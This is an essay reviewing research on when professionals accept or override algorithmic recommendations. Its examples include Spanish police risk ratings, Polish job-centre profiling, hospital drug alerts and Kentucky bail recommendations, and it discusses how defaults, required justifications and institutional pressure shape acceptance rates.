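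In *Explaining Away AI Insights*, from the Smith School of Business, 363 business students set a rental price, saw a recommended price and could ask for an explanation before deciding. Only half asked for one, and students asked less often when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how people respond to advice from a source they did not choose. Their 292 participants, mostly students at a Swiss technical university, forecast mathematics scores in a task from Dietvorst and colleagues (2016). Before each block of five forecasts, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew the two were equally accurate on average, and the researchers had selected human estimates that nearly matched the model's.

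Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when the estimate automatically became the final forecast, and 73% of the time when they could adjust it, as in the earlier work on adjustable forecasts. The alternative was always someone else's estimate, so we can't conclude from either figure that people prefer an algorithm to their own judgment.

In the adjustable version, the form already contained the estimate, so participants could accept it by doing nothing. They still changed 63% of the estimates. Pre-filling an answer is evidently not enough to produce near-total acceptance, at least when changing it takes only seconds. Sele and Chugunova write in a summary for the Oxford Business Law Blog that participants were less likely to adjust the algorithm's estimates, but the paper shows that participants adjusted estimates from both sources equally often. When participants made a change,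 they moved the algorithm's estimates slightly less, by about 10.5 percentiles compared with 11.4 for the other source.

Participants' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. Forecasts were off by 18.0 percentiles on average when people could adjust them and by 17.4 when they could not. Participants were also slightly less likely to change the worst estimates (60%) than the others (64%).

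In the adjustable version, participants had a 40% chance of getting the source they had not chosen. They adjusted 65% of estimates from an unwanted source and 62% from a chosen one, a difference that did not hold up in further analysis. The adjustments were also similar in size and accuracy, so imposing a source had little or no effect on how people used it. But everyone received advice, so the experiment does not show how people treat advice when they would have preferred none.

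### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

People ask for advice mainly when they are unsure, and unsure people are easier to persuade. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of requesting advice by comparing professionals who consult an algorithm with those who don't, or with those who see its output on every case.

Suppose an officer handles 100 cases, feeling unsure about 20 and confident about 80. The algorithm disagrees with the officer in 10 of the unsure cases and 20 of the confident ones. Whether or not they asked for the advice, the officer follows it in 6 of those 10 cases and 2 of those 20. If the officer can choose when to consult the algorithm, they do so only when unsure, and follow it in 60% of the disagreements they see. If the advice appears in every case, they follow it in 8 of 30 disagreements, or 27%. Asking for advice doesn't make the officer more receptive in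 this example, but a researcher comparing the two rates might conclude that it does. The imposed system also changes more decisions (8 instead of 6), even though the officer appears to resist it more.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) shows that comparing people who request advice with people who decline it can be misleading. In the first study, 200 Americans planned events such as a camping trip and could request a plan written by ChatGPT. Those who requested it started out less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI than those who declined. Afterwards, those who had declined were more confident in themselves than before. But when the researchers randomly assigned 300 other people to receive advice or not, receiving it raised people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. The first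 study alone might have suggested that working without AI builds self-confidence.

Requesting advice did not make people careful with it. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan, and people who chose to obtain or rely on the plans did not check them thoroughly.

Randomly assigning professionals to see advice can show how it affects their decisions, but isolating the effect of asking for it takes a more elaborate experiment. Professionals would first record their own decision in each case and say whether they would like advice. The researchers would then randomly let them request it, show it automatically or withhold it. In cases where professionals wanted advice, any difference in decisions between those who requested it and those who saw it automatically would be the effect of asking. Cases where they did not want advice but saw it anyway would show how they treat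 an imposed recommendation. Cases without advice would show how often they change their minds unaided. However, saying you would like advice is already close to asking for it, so the researchers might do better to infer the wish from how confident professionals say they are.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses part of this design. It records whether participants want to discuss each task with an AI, then compares the conversation's effect on tasks where they wanted one and tasks where they didn't. If anything, participants wanted conversations on tasks where the AI's advice made choices converge more.

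Letting people choose when to get advice complicates research, but it can help them make better decisions. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied the effect of second opinions on how people used an AI's recommendations. When a second opinion always appeared, people relied less on the AI when it was wrong but also rejected more of its good advice. When they could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion, they sometimes relied less on the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its good advice.

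### Optional and compulsory algorithms at work

Two field experiments with sales staff cover both optional and mandatory use of an algorithm. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports an experiment at a company that ran drinks vending machines in Tokyo, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock in each machine. The workers had incentives to increase sales, and simulations suggested that the algorithm could do so, but on average the workers did not follow it, and revenue did not rise.

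According to HKUST (2022), the university that publicised the research, workers mainly blamed the extra work. Ignoring the algorithm was easier than following it, whereas a form already filled in with the algorithm's answer makes following it easier. High performers were especially likely to ignore the algorithm. When Kawaguchi built workers' own sales forecasts into it, some workers, particularly high performers, became more willing to follow it. HKUST (2023) describes the overall improvement as slight.

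In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues studied a Chinese online education company whose sales workers booked teachers for prospective customers. Workers could pick a teacher from a list or let an algorithm choose. They used the algorithm for only about a fifth of bookings, and often for the customers least likely to buy. The workers in Kawaguchi's study similarly avoided using the algorithm on the busiest vending machines.

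For three weeks in 2019, the company randomly assigned 59 workers to use the algorithm, 53 to book by hand, and 59 to a group that could still choose. In the following month, the workers who had been required to use the algorithm used it 15.8 percentage points more than the free-choice group. They also used it more for promising customers. Departures do not explain the result, since 11 workers left the compulsory group during the experiment and 12 left the free-choice group.

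Cao and colleagues think the workers learned that the algorithm was better than they had assumed. In the compulsory group, workers whose sales rates improved more during the three weeks used the algorithm more later. Habit would not explain this pattern, though the workers' sales rates were not randomly assigned. The group as a whole did not sell significantly more than the free-choice group, so its workers may have learned that the algorithm was about as good as they were. They still made most bookings by hand after the experiment.

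Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, by one of the researchers, describes a vicious cycle in which workers give the algorithm poor customers, see poor results and trust it less. This resembles verification bias, because people judge the tool on unrepresentative cases. However, the evidence that poor results reduce trust is weak, because before the experiment workers' use of the algorithm did not respond to how well its recent bookings had turned out.

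Imposing an algorithm's decisions can also lower performance. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either a manager or an algorithm decided which cases each analyst received. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm decided, but suggested completion dates raised that share by about 4 points.

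### Seeing, responding and following

"Imposed" can mean that a professional has to see a recommendation, respond to it or follow it. Professionals who only have to see it can ignore it. Those who have to respond must accept or reject it, perhaps with a reason, and may still reject it almost every time, as doctors do with many medication alerts. Those who have to follow it have no choice, so their acceptance rate is not evidence of their opinion. The Chinese company's algorithm was imposed in this last sense, because its screen no longer displayed a list of teachers to choose from.

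*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases alone and six with an AI. The AI showed some clinicians every prediction. For others, it withheld its inaccurate predictions and displayed a message deferring to the clinician. Withholding inaccurate predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition the patient has. The experiment varied which predictions clinicians saw, but not whether they had asked for them.

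The evidence on having to respond to advice comes from online workers and students. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of making online workers type a correction. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) compared students who had to justify accepting or rejecting each of an AI's writing suggestions with students who only had to choose. Neither experiment tested how police officers or doctors react to having to justify an override.

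Experiments in China and Peru have tested compulsory use on working staff, but in neither did staff have to approve a risk rating they might later have to defend. VioGén requires officers to see a rating and lets them change it, so a more relevant experiment would compare officers who see every rating with officers who can choose when to look. Without that comparison, compulsory use can explain why officers who distrust the system still see its ratings, but not why they accept them.

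## Override rates in deployed systems

Acceptance rates in systems that professionals use every day range from about 4% to more than 99%. Spanish police and Polish job-centre staff have left almost every rating unchanged, while hospital doctors dismiss most of the safety warnings that interrupt them as they prescribe. Comparing these workplaces gives a first, rough test of the four reconciliations.

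### Risk ratings in Spanish police stations

To rate a woman's risk in VioGén, a police officer interviews her, consults documents and witnesses, and answers 35 questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon. The software then gives one of five ratings. A woman at negligible or low risk mostly gets follow-up calls, while one at extreme risk gets round-the-clock protection. According to The Star, the police were sceptical of the software at first, but it soon became part of their everyday work.

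Its mistakes come to light, at least when a rating is too low. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported further harm. A Spanish judicial agency has reported the ratings of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 had a negligible or low rating. Some of these deaths became national news. In 2022 the police accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, and he killed her seven weeks later.

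The published figures don't show whether acceptance fell as such cases became known. The 95% figure may date from 2014, and later reports repeat it without giving yearly changes.

The deaths also don't show that officers should override more often. About 83% of active cases in 2024 had a rating in the lowest categories, but only 56% of the women in the judicial reports did. On those figures, women with higher ratings were almost four times as likely to be killed as women with low ones, so the ratings do contain information about risk. The comparison is crude because it sets deaths over more than a decade against one year's caseload. Women with higher ratings also had more protection, which probably narrowed the difference.

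Officers have practical reasons not to raise a low rating, whatever they think of the software. An officer who raises a rating is asking for patrols that the station may not have. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. A commander in Seville told the paper that about 20 new cases arrive every day and that his force could not protect every victim.

The acceptance rate counts only the police officer's decision, but a rating can also influence people who never had the chance to accept or reject it. In 2016 a judge refused a woman a restraining order, citing her negligible rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. When Hemid's brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police would do nothing because her score was low.

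In January 2025 the government announced a revised version, VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her. The article repeats the 95% acceptance rate, but that figure describes the old version and will be hard to compare with the new rate. An officer who would once have raised "no risk" to "low" no longer needs to, so acceptance could rise even if officers treat the software exactly as before.

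### Validators in Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia use a similar tool, RisCanvi, to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, harm themselves, become violent in prison or fail to return from leave. Staff interview each inmate every six months and enter 10 to 43 risk factors, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 of RisCanvi's 750 daily users are validators, who decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decisions match the software's in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

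This match concerns only the risk level, not the decisions that follow from it, such as parole. The official stressed that no rating guarantees or prevents release. Prison staff could therefore accept nearly every rating and still often depart from it when deciding what to do with the inmate. The figure is also one official's estimate, and nobody outside the prison service had audited the tool in its first eleven years.

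An official report from 2014 gives a rough idea of how accurate the ratings that validators agreed with were. RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend, and a low rating to 57% of those who did not. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended. Out of every 1,000 inmates, the software would have rated about 467 as medium or high risk, and only 84 of them would have reoffended.

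A validator who knew this might still have good reason to accept the ratings. Most of the 467 would not reoffend, but the validator has no obvious way to tell who would, and a medium rating does not predict that a particular person will commit a crime. Overriding at random would make the ratings worse. A high acceptance rate for a tool with many false alarms is a sign of compliance bias only if the validators could have recognised some of the false alarms.

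Both Spanish figures come from officials responsible for the systems, and the psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo worked on both systems, so the figures are less independent than they look. Better records exist for a Polish system that the government has since abandoned.

### A Polish tool that staff seldom corrected

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" by their supposed chances of finding work. Eight of its 24 questions drew on existing records, and a counsellor answered the other 16 after talking to the person. Each answer earned points, and the total determined the profile. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which shut them out of most help, and they could not appeal.

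Counsellors could change the profile but hardly ever did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors altered 0.58% of profiles. Their later work puts the figure below 4%. The reported override rate of under 1% is therefore right for the early period but may be too low for the whole time the system was in use.

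Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, which shows little independence given how many clients each had. The average counsellor had 234 clients in 2014, so at a rate of 0.58% they would have changed between one and two profiles. If the changes had been spread randomly among counsellors, about three quarters would have made at least one. The lower actual share suggests that overrides were concentrated among certain counsellors or offices, but caseloads varied so much that this is only weak evidence.

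Local management could be one reason for such a concentration. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In those offices, a counsellor who disagreed with a profile would have had to go against their manager to override it.

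To change a profile, counsellors also had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software warned them that it recorded all changes. Leaving the profile alone required no justification. This arrangement made the profile both the default and the option the institution endorsed. The Polish figures cannot separate the effect of having to type a reason from the effect of worrying about who would read it.

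An official evaluation found that 44% of job-centre staff thought the tool useless in their daily work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). These staff did not necessarily think the tool was wrong. A counsellor might find it useless because it only confirmed what they already thought, and would then have no reason to override it.

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) provides stronger evidence. It uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why staff in Polish job centres were reluctant to overrule an algorithm they criticised, and traces the reluctance to the policy itself and to conditions there. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) also points to professional norms and the design of the technology, and argues that earlier research had paid too much attention to mental limitations.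 The Polish case is the best example here of people complying with a tool they disliked. Neither trust in algorithms nor ignorance of their faults would explain that compliance.

Counsellors may also have had little to gain by overriding. A better profile gave someone the right to apply for help, but job centres had too little money to help everyone who qualified. The centres could also earn bonuses for good results, which encouraged staff to choose the most promising candidates. A counsellor who moved someone out of the third profile would have had to justify in writing a change that might not get that person a place on any programme.

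### Disagreement that never reaches the record

The Polish override rate does not include an easier way to disagree with the software. Counsellors chose how to record people's answers, so they could influence the profile before the software calculated it. People who came to the job centre did not see the list of possible answers, and many questions were vague enough to be read in several ways.

For example, the list of reasons for difficulty finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was personal hygiene. Some counsellors asked more questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health, that also applied. Others decided that a homeless person belonged in the third profile and made sure the person was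 placed there, whatever the score.

*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes three ways clerks used the tool. Many treated the computer's answer as final. Others treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. If a clerk chose answers to get the desired profile, the ministry's statistics would show an accepted recommendation.

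The low override rate therefore includes both obedience and quiet resistance, along with many cases in which the counsellor probably had no firm opinion. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 more than two thirds took four minutes or less, which leaves at most about 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In one understaffed office, staff processed 60 to 70 people a day. A counsellor working at that speed may accept a profile because they have not had time to form a different view.

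Officers can influence VioGén ratings in the same way, since they enter the answers that produce the rating. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger could settle doubtful answers so as to raise her score. Incomplete answers can also make the rating wrong. One woman told The Star that she repeatedly received low ratings because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and that her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her. The officers who accepted her earlier ratings may have had no evidence to justify changing them.

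### A British tool with unequal paperwork

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases immigration staff should act on next. It applies fixed rules to people's records and lists the results in order of priority. Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year requesting documents about the tool, reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these differences push officials with heavy caseloads toward accepting recommendations.

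The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, records the Home Office's account. The department says it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It adds that accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents and did not study how officials behave.

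Both descriptions can be true, because a department can tell its staff to reject bad recommendations and still make rejecting them more work. But officials also have to enter an accepted action elsewhere, which complicates Privacy International's argument. An official who wants to save effort has to weigh writing an explanation for a rejection now against doing more casework later after accepting.

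The longer period for changing a rejection could also work in either direction. An unsure official might prefer to reject because they can reverse the decision later, or to accept because the matter is then closed and nobody can press them to reconsider. Only the rule about explanations clearly favours acceptance.

Privacy International repeated its criticism in a complaint to the regulator in August 2025. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) also describes a second tool, which the Home Office uses when it reviews whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The tool typically recommends keeping the tag or switching the person to a device that is not attached to the body, and reviewers can only accept or reject the recommendation. A reviewer who thinks the person should have no device might accept the recommendation only because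 rejecting it seems worse, and the acceptance would then reveal very little about their opinion.

IPIC has no public acceptance rate, so it is an example of a design that should produce compliance, but not evidence that the design does so. A useful test would be to stop requiring explanations for rejections in randomly chosen offices, or to require them for acceptances too.

### Where professionals override most recommendations

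Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations or excessive doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 articles and found that the average share of warnings doctors overrode ranged from 46% to 96%.

Many of these overrides were good decisions. Expert reviewers considered 29% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study, and the share varied a great deal with the type of warning. Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A general rule about drug combinations can miss facts like a patient's past tolerance. Acceptance rates alone therefore don't prove either algorithm aversion or compliance bias.

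The warnings also differ from VioGén's ratings in when they appear, which makes the percentages hard to compare. VioGén rates every woman, including those whose rating matches the officer's own judgment. A drug warning appears only after the doctor has ordered something that the software is programmed to flag. Nearly every warning therefore marks a disagreement, and the statistics leave out the many prescriptions that triggered no warning.

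Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions and the software issues warnings about 60 of them. The doctor changes 6 and leaves the other 54 as they were. Counting only the warnings, the doctor accepted 10% and looks defiant. But if the absence of a warning counts as approval, 946 of the 1,000 prescriptions ended up in line with the software, an acceptance rate of about 95%, the same as the Spanish police officer's.

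Shop managers can also be reluctant to follow recommendations. Caro and Saez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how managers at the fashion chain Zara responded to software that recommended prices during seven clearance sales. Managers followed its recommendations more often when the software predicted that an item would sell out before the sale ended. This is consistent with managers paying more attention to stock and sales than to revenue, which the software was designed to maximise. Two changes that drew their attention to revenue made them follow the recommendations more often, and revenue rose.

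Some of the apparent distrust at Zara was therefore disagreement about goals. A manager who wants to empty the shelves has a reason to reject a price that would earn more money but sell fewer clothes, even if they trust the software's forecasts. The relationship between workload and compliance varied. Managers in Zara's own shops departed from the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to depart from them less often. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI when they were short of time.

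Other commercial workers have shown similar independence, including the Tokyo vending-machine staff in Kawaguchi's experiment and the Chinese sales workers in Cao and colleagues' study.

### Comparing the workflows

The table compares these systems, but the figures in its second column do not all measure the same thing. The figure for drug warnings counts only cases in which the software issued a warning.

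| Workflow | Acceptance rate | Default position | Who must justify what | Whether errors become visible | Requested or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spanish police | About 95% | The software's rating | Officers need evidence to overrule | Low ratings, if the woman reports new abuse or is killed | Imposed |
| RisCanvi, Catalan prisons | 95% or more, by an official's estimate | A validator settles the level | Unclear | Low ratings, if a released inmate reoffends | Imposed |
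| Profiling, Polish job centres | 99.4% early on, above 96% in later work | The software's profile | Counsellors, for changes only | Rarely, since no outcome proves a profile wrong | Imposed |
| IPIC, British Home Office | Not public | None, since staff accept or reject | Officials, for rejections only | Unclear | Imposed |
| Drug warnings, hospitals | About 4% to 54% | The doctor's order is already entered | Doctors often give a reason for overriding | False alarms, if the patient takes the drug unharmed | Imposed |
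| Clearance prices, Zara | Partial, and higher after two changes | The manager sets the price | Following the software was voluntary | Sales are visible, but not what the other price would have earned | Imposed |
| Teacher bookings, Chinese education company | Used for about 20% of bookings | The worker picks a teacher | Using the software was voluntary | Partly, when the customer buys or does not | Requested |

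The default position fits the pattern best. Professionals accept the software's answer very often when it is in place before they commit to one, and much less often when they act first or have to enter a decision anyway. RisCanvi is a partial exception because a validator has to settle the risk level, although they can already see the software's rating. Sele and Chugunova's participants also changed most of their pre-filled estimates, so a default alone probably doesn't produce 95% acceptance.

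Institutional endorsement may well help keep override rates low. In Poland, the ministry recorded each change counsellors made to the algorithm's result, and some managers forbade changes, whereas Zara let its managers decide. The comparison with hospitals suggests that having to give a reason is not enough to stop people from overriding. Doctors often have to give one too, but they can usually do so in a few words and may not expect anybody to question it, while Polish counsellors had to write a justification that the ministry might read. Employers can go further, and some American insurers have reportedly set their staff targets for following the algorithm.

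Error visibility explains less. It fits the drug warnings, because doctors often see patients take a questioned drug without harm and may conclude that the next warning is also a false alarm. They learn less from the warnings they obey, because they never find out whether the drug would have been safe. De Véricourt and Gurkan's verification bias works in a similar way. But newspapers have reported VioGén's worst errors for years, and there is no sign that officers have stopped accepting its ratings.

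Whether professionals asked for the advice doesn't explain the difference in acceptance rates either. Police officers and hospital doctors both see recommendations they didn't request, but respond in opposite ways. Workers consulted the only optional tool in the table for just 20% of bookings, as one would expect if people avoid algorithms they distrust. That figure doesn't show how they would have treated its advice on the other bookings.

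These explanations are also hard to separate from each other and from the kind of work. The three systems with known high acceptance all belong to public bodies that rate people, two of them to ration scarce help. The three with lower acceptance concern decisions that doctors, managers and sales workers regard as their own, and about which they often have information the software lacks. Nobody has separated these factors by moving a tool to a different kind of workplace, or by having Polish counsellors fill in the profile before the software does. Public employment cannot be the whole explanation, because American bail judges often override recommendations.

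The effect of the default is especially hard to separate from the effect of the software's coverage. A tool that rates every case can supply a ready-made answer, and many of its recommendations will be uncontroversial. A tool that only flags problems with a professional's decisions can't do so until the professional acts, and nearly all its recommendations will be unwelcome. The first kind would have the higher acceptance rate even if defaults had no effect.

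### What an acceptance rate leaves out

An acceptance rate does not show how often professionals privately disagreed with the software. Suppose officers handle 1,000 cases and override 50 ratings, all of which they disagreed with. If they disagreed with D ratings in total, they followed D − 50 ratings despite disagreeing, or (D − 50) ÷ D of the ratings they disagreed with.

| Private disagreements | Overrides | Conceded | Share of disagreements conceded |
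|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| 300 | 50 | 250 | 83% |

The acceptance rate is 95% in every row, so an inspector who saw only the override log could not tell these officers apart.

For VioGén, a guess at the upper limit on how often officers gave way when they disagreed with the software is 82%. This assumes that officers, like the software, would put 83% of women in the lowest categories and 17% in the higher ones, but that their judgments were unrelated to the software's. They would then agree on 72% of women by chance (0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17) and disagree on about 282 in every 1,000. With 50 overrides per 1,000, they would have given way in the other 232 disagreements. Real officers look at much of the same evidence as the software, so they probably disagree less often, which would lower the figure. The calculation also ignores disagreements within each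 group of categories, such as between high and extreme risk, which would raise it.

The Polish rate is more informative because it is so low. Counsellors overrode about 6 profiles in every 1,000. If they privately disagreed with 20 in every 1,000, they conceded 14 of them, or about 70%, and if they disagreed with 50, they conceded about 88%. It seems unlikely that staff who criticised the tool objected to fewer than 2% of its results. However, they may have resolved some objections by choosing different answers, which would not really be conceding.

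Even knowing how many times professionals gave way to the software would not show whether they were wrong to do so, because that depends on how often the software was right in those cases. Suppose officers gave way in 250 cases, and the software was right in 200 of them and the officers in the other 50. Giving way would have prevented 200 mistakes and caused 50. If the officers had been right in 200, those figures would be reversed.

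A workplace could measure private disagreement by asking professionals, in a random sample of cases, to record a decision before they see the software's recommendation. The sample would show how often they disagree with the software, and the remaining cases would show how often they override it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to The Star that people should always decide first. Doing so in every case would change how often they override the software, since people tend to stick to an answer once they have given it.

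## Natural experiments with judges and caseworkers

When a new policy or a software fault changes what professionals see while the cases stay much the same, researchers can sometimes find out what those professionals would have decided without a recommendation. These natural experiments are usually less tightly controlled than laboratory studies, but they involve real professionals making decisions about real people.

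### A new recommendation for Kentucky's judges

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 of these cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

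Throughout that period, court staff used the same 12 questions to give each defendant a score from 0 to 24. For example, a pending case added seven points and an earlier felony conviction one. Judges heard only the resulting risk level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

In June 2011, a state law meant to reduce the jail population took effect. It recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could still require it if they gave a reason, and a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

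The law recommended that judges waive money bail much more often than they had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff for the recommendation at a score of 4 instead of 14.

Albright's first comparison, a difference-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a control group. They had no recommendation before or after the law, so any change in how judges treated them must have had some other cause. Albright subtracts that change from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants. By this measure, the law raised their share without money bail by about 15 percentage points, a roughly 50% increase from 31%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

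This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Their trends matched before the law, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data to check because the scoring method had changed in March 2011.

The second comparison includes only defendants near the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is much like someone who scores 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. The judge also hears "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and felony convictions are more common just above the cut-off. These differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracts the earlier gap in judges' decisions from the later one. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges waived money bail just below each cut-off than just above it.

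| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants who scored 14, so a difference of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

Some of the 6.2-point effect may not be due to the recommendation. The law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to levels they would not have heard before the law. In the second row of the table, defendants on both sides of the cut-off had the same recommendation, so the gap between them reflects only the level. The gap before the law was 80% as large as the gap after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Albright calculates that the remaining 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2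 points. This leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, or an increase of 30% to 40%.

The range does not account for chance variation, and the estimates of the gaps before the law are imprecise. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same formula would put the lower limit at about zero. The estimate for these marginal cases has already fallen once, from 50% in Albright's March 2024 draft.

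Another of Albright's checks is more convincing. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges didn't need a score to know they were low risk. The share of these defendants without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The Kentucky figures also give a rough idea of how often judges followed a recommendation they disagreed with. Before the law, judges required money in about 69 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk cases, so they would have disagreed with the recommendation in about that many. Afterwards they required it in about 54. So they followed the recommendation in about 15 of 69 disagreements, or 22%, and overrode it in the other 54. The true share may be a little lower, because some of the change may come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. The recommendation changed about one decision in seven, although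 someone who saw only the 54% override rate might conclude that judges were ignoring it.

### Why the judges changed their decisions

If recommendations only informed judges about risk, this one should have had little effect, because most judges already knew the risk level. Albright argues that it reduced their liability. When a defendant commits a crime after release without money bail, the judge's decision looks like a mistake, but if the legislature recommended that decision, it takes some of the blame, as Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*. In the threshold model, a bad release would then harm the judge less, so the judge would be willing to release defendants at a higher level of risk.

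Albright supports this with anecdotes. During recent bail reforms in New York, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. People called for his removal partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

But the Kentucky data record only what judges decided, and several other motives could have produced the same decisions. Judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature's advice even if nobody would have blamed them for ignoring it. They may also have wanted to avoid giving a reason, although that took only a few words on the phone. Or, since the word "moderate" doesn't specify how likely a defendant is to offend, they may have taken the law's recommendation to mean that moderate risk was lower than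 it sounded. That would not explain the increase for defendants with no risk factors, though.

The current abstract on the website of the Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, no longer mentions liability. It attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort or a sense of duty as well as blame.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* comes closer to testing the effect of blame because it compares judges' decisions under more and less public scrutiny. Judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. This fits fear of blame better than Weitzner's model, in which career pressure leads people to override more. However, judges who wanted to look tough before an election might have detained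 these defendants whatever the algorithm recommended. Interviews with judges can provide more evidence about their motives, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy.

### Whether the effect lasted

Megan Stevenson was the first to study the Kentucky law, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), and found that its effect faded. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but Stevenson told the magazine that judges later returned to their previous habits. Albright's estimate is an average over the two years after the law, so it may not show a decline within that period. Kentucky also replaced the scoring tool in July 2013, which may have contributed to any later decline.

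The fading is hard to reconcile with the liability explanation, because the law remained in force and its protection should have lasted too. Perhaps judges found that they were still blamed when a released defendant committed a crime, or perhaps they had paid more attention to the recommendation when it was new.

Changing bail decisions also reduced the jail population less than the legislature had hoped. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Waiving money bail doesn't always keep someone out of jail, because some defendants would have paid and gone home anyway.

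The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, which can affect some groups more than others. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright (2019) found that the racial gap in incarceration grew after the Kentucky reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

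### Software that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the recommendations of its risk assessment tool in the opposite direction. Its officers use the tool when deciding whether to detain noncitizens. Until June 2017, the tool recommended release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two thirds, after which the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. The tool had already stopped recommending release on bond in about February 2015, according to a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020).

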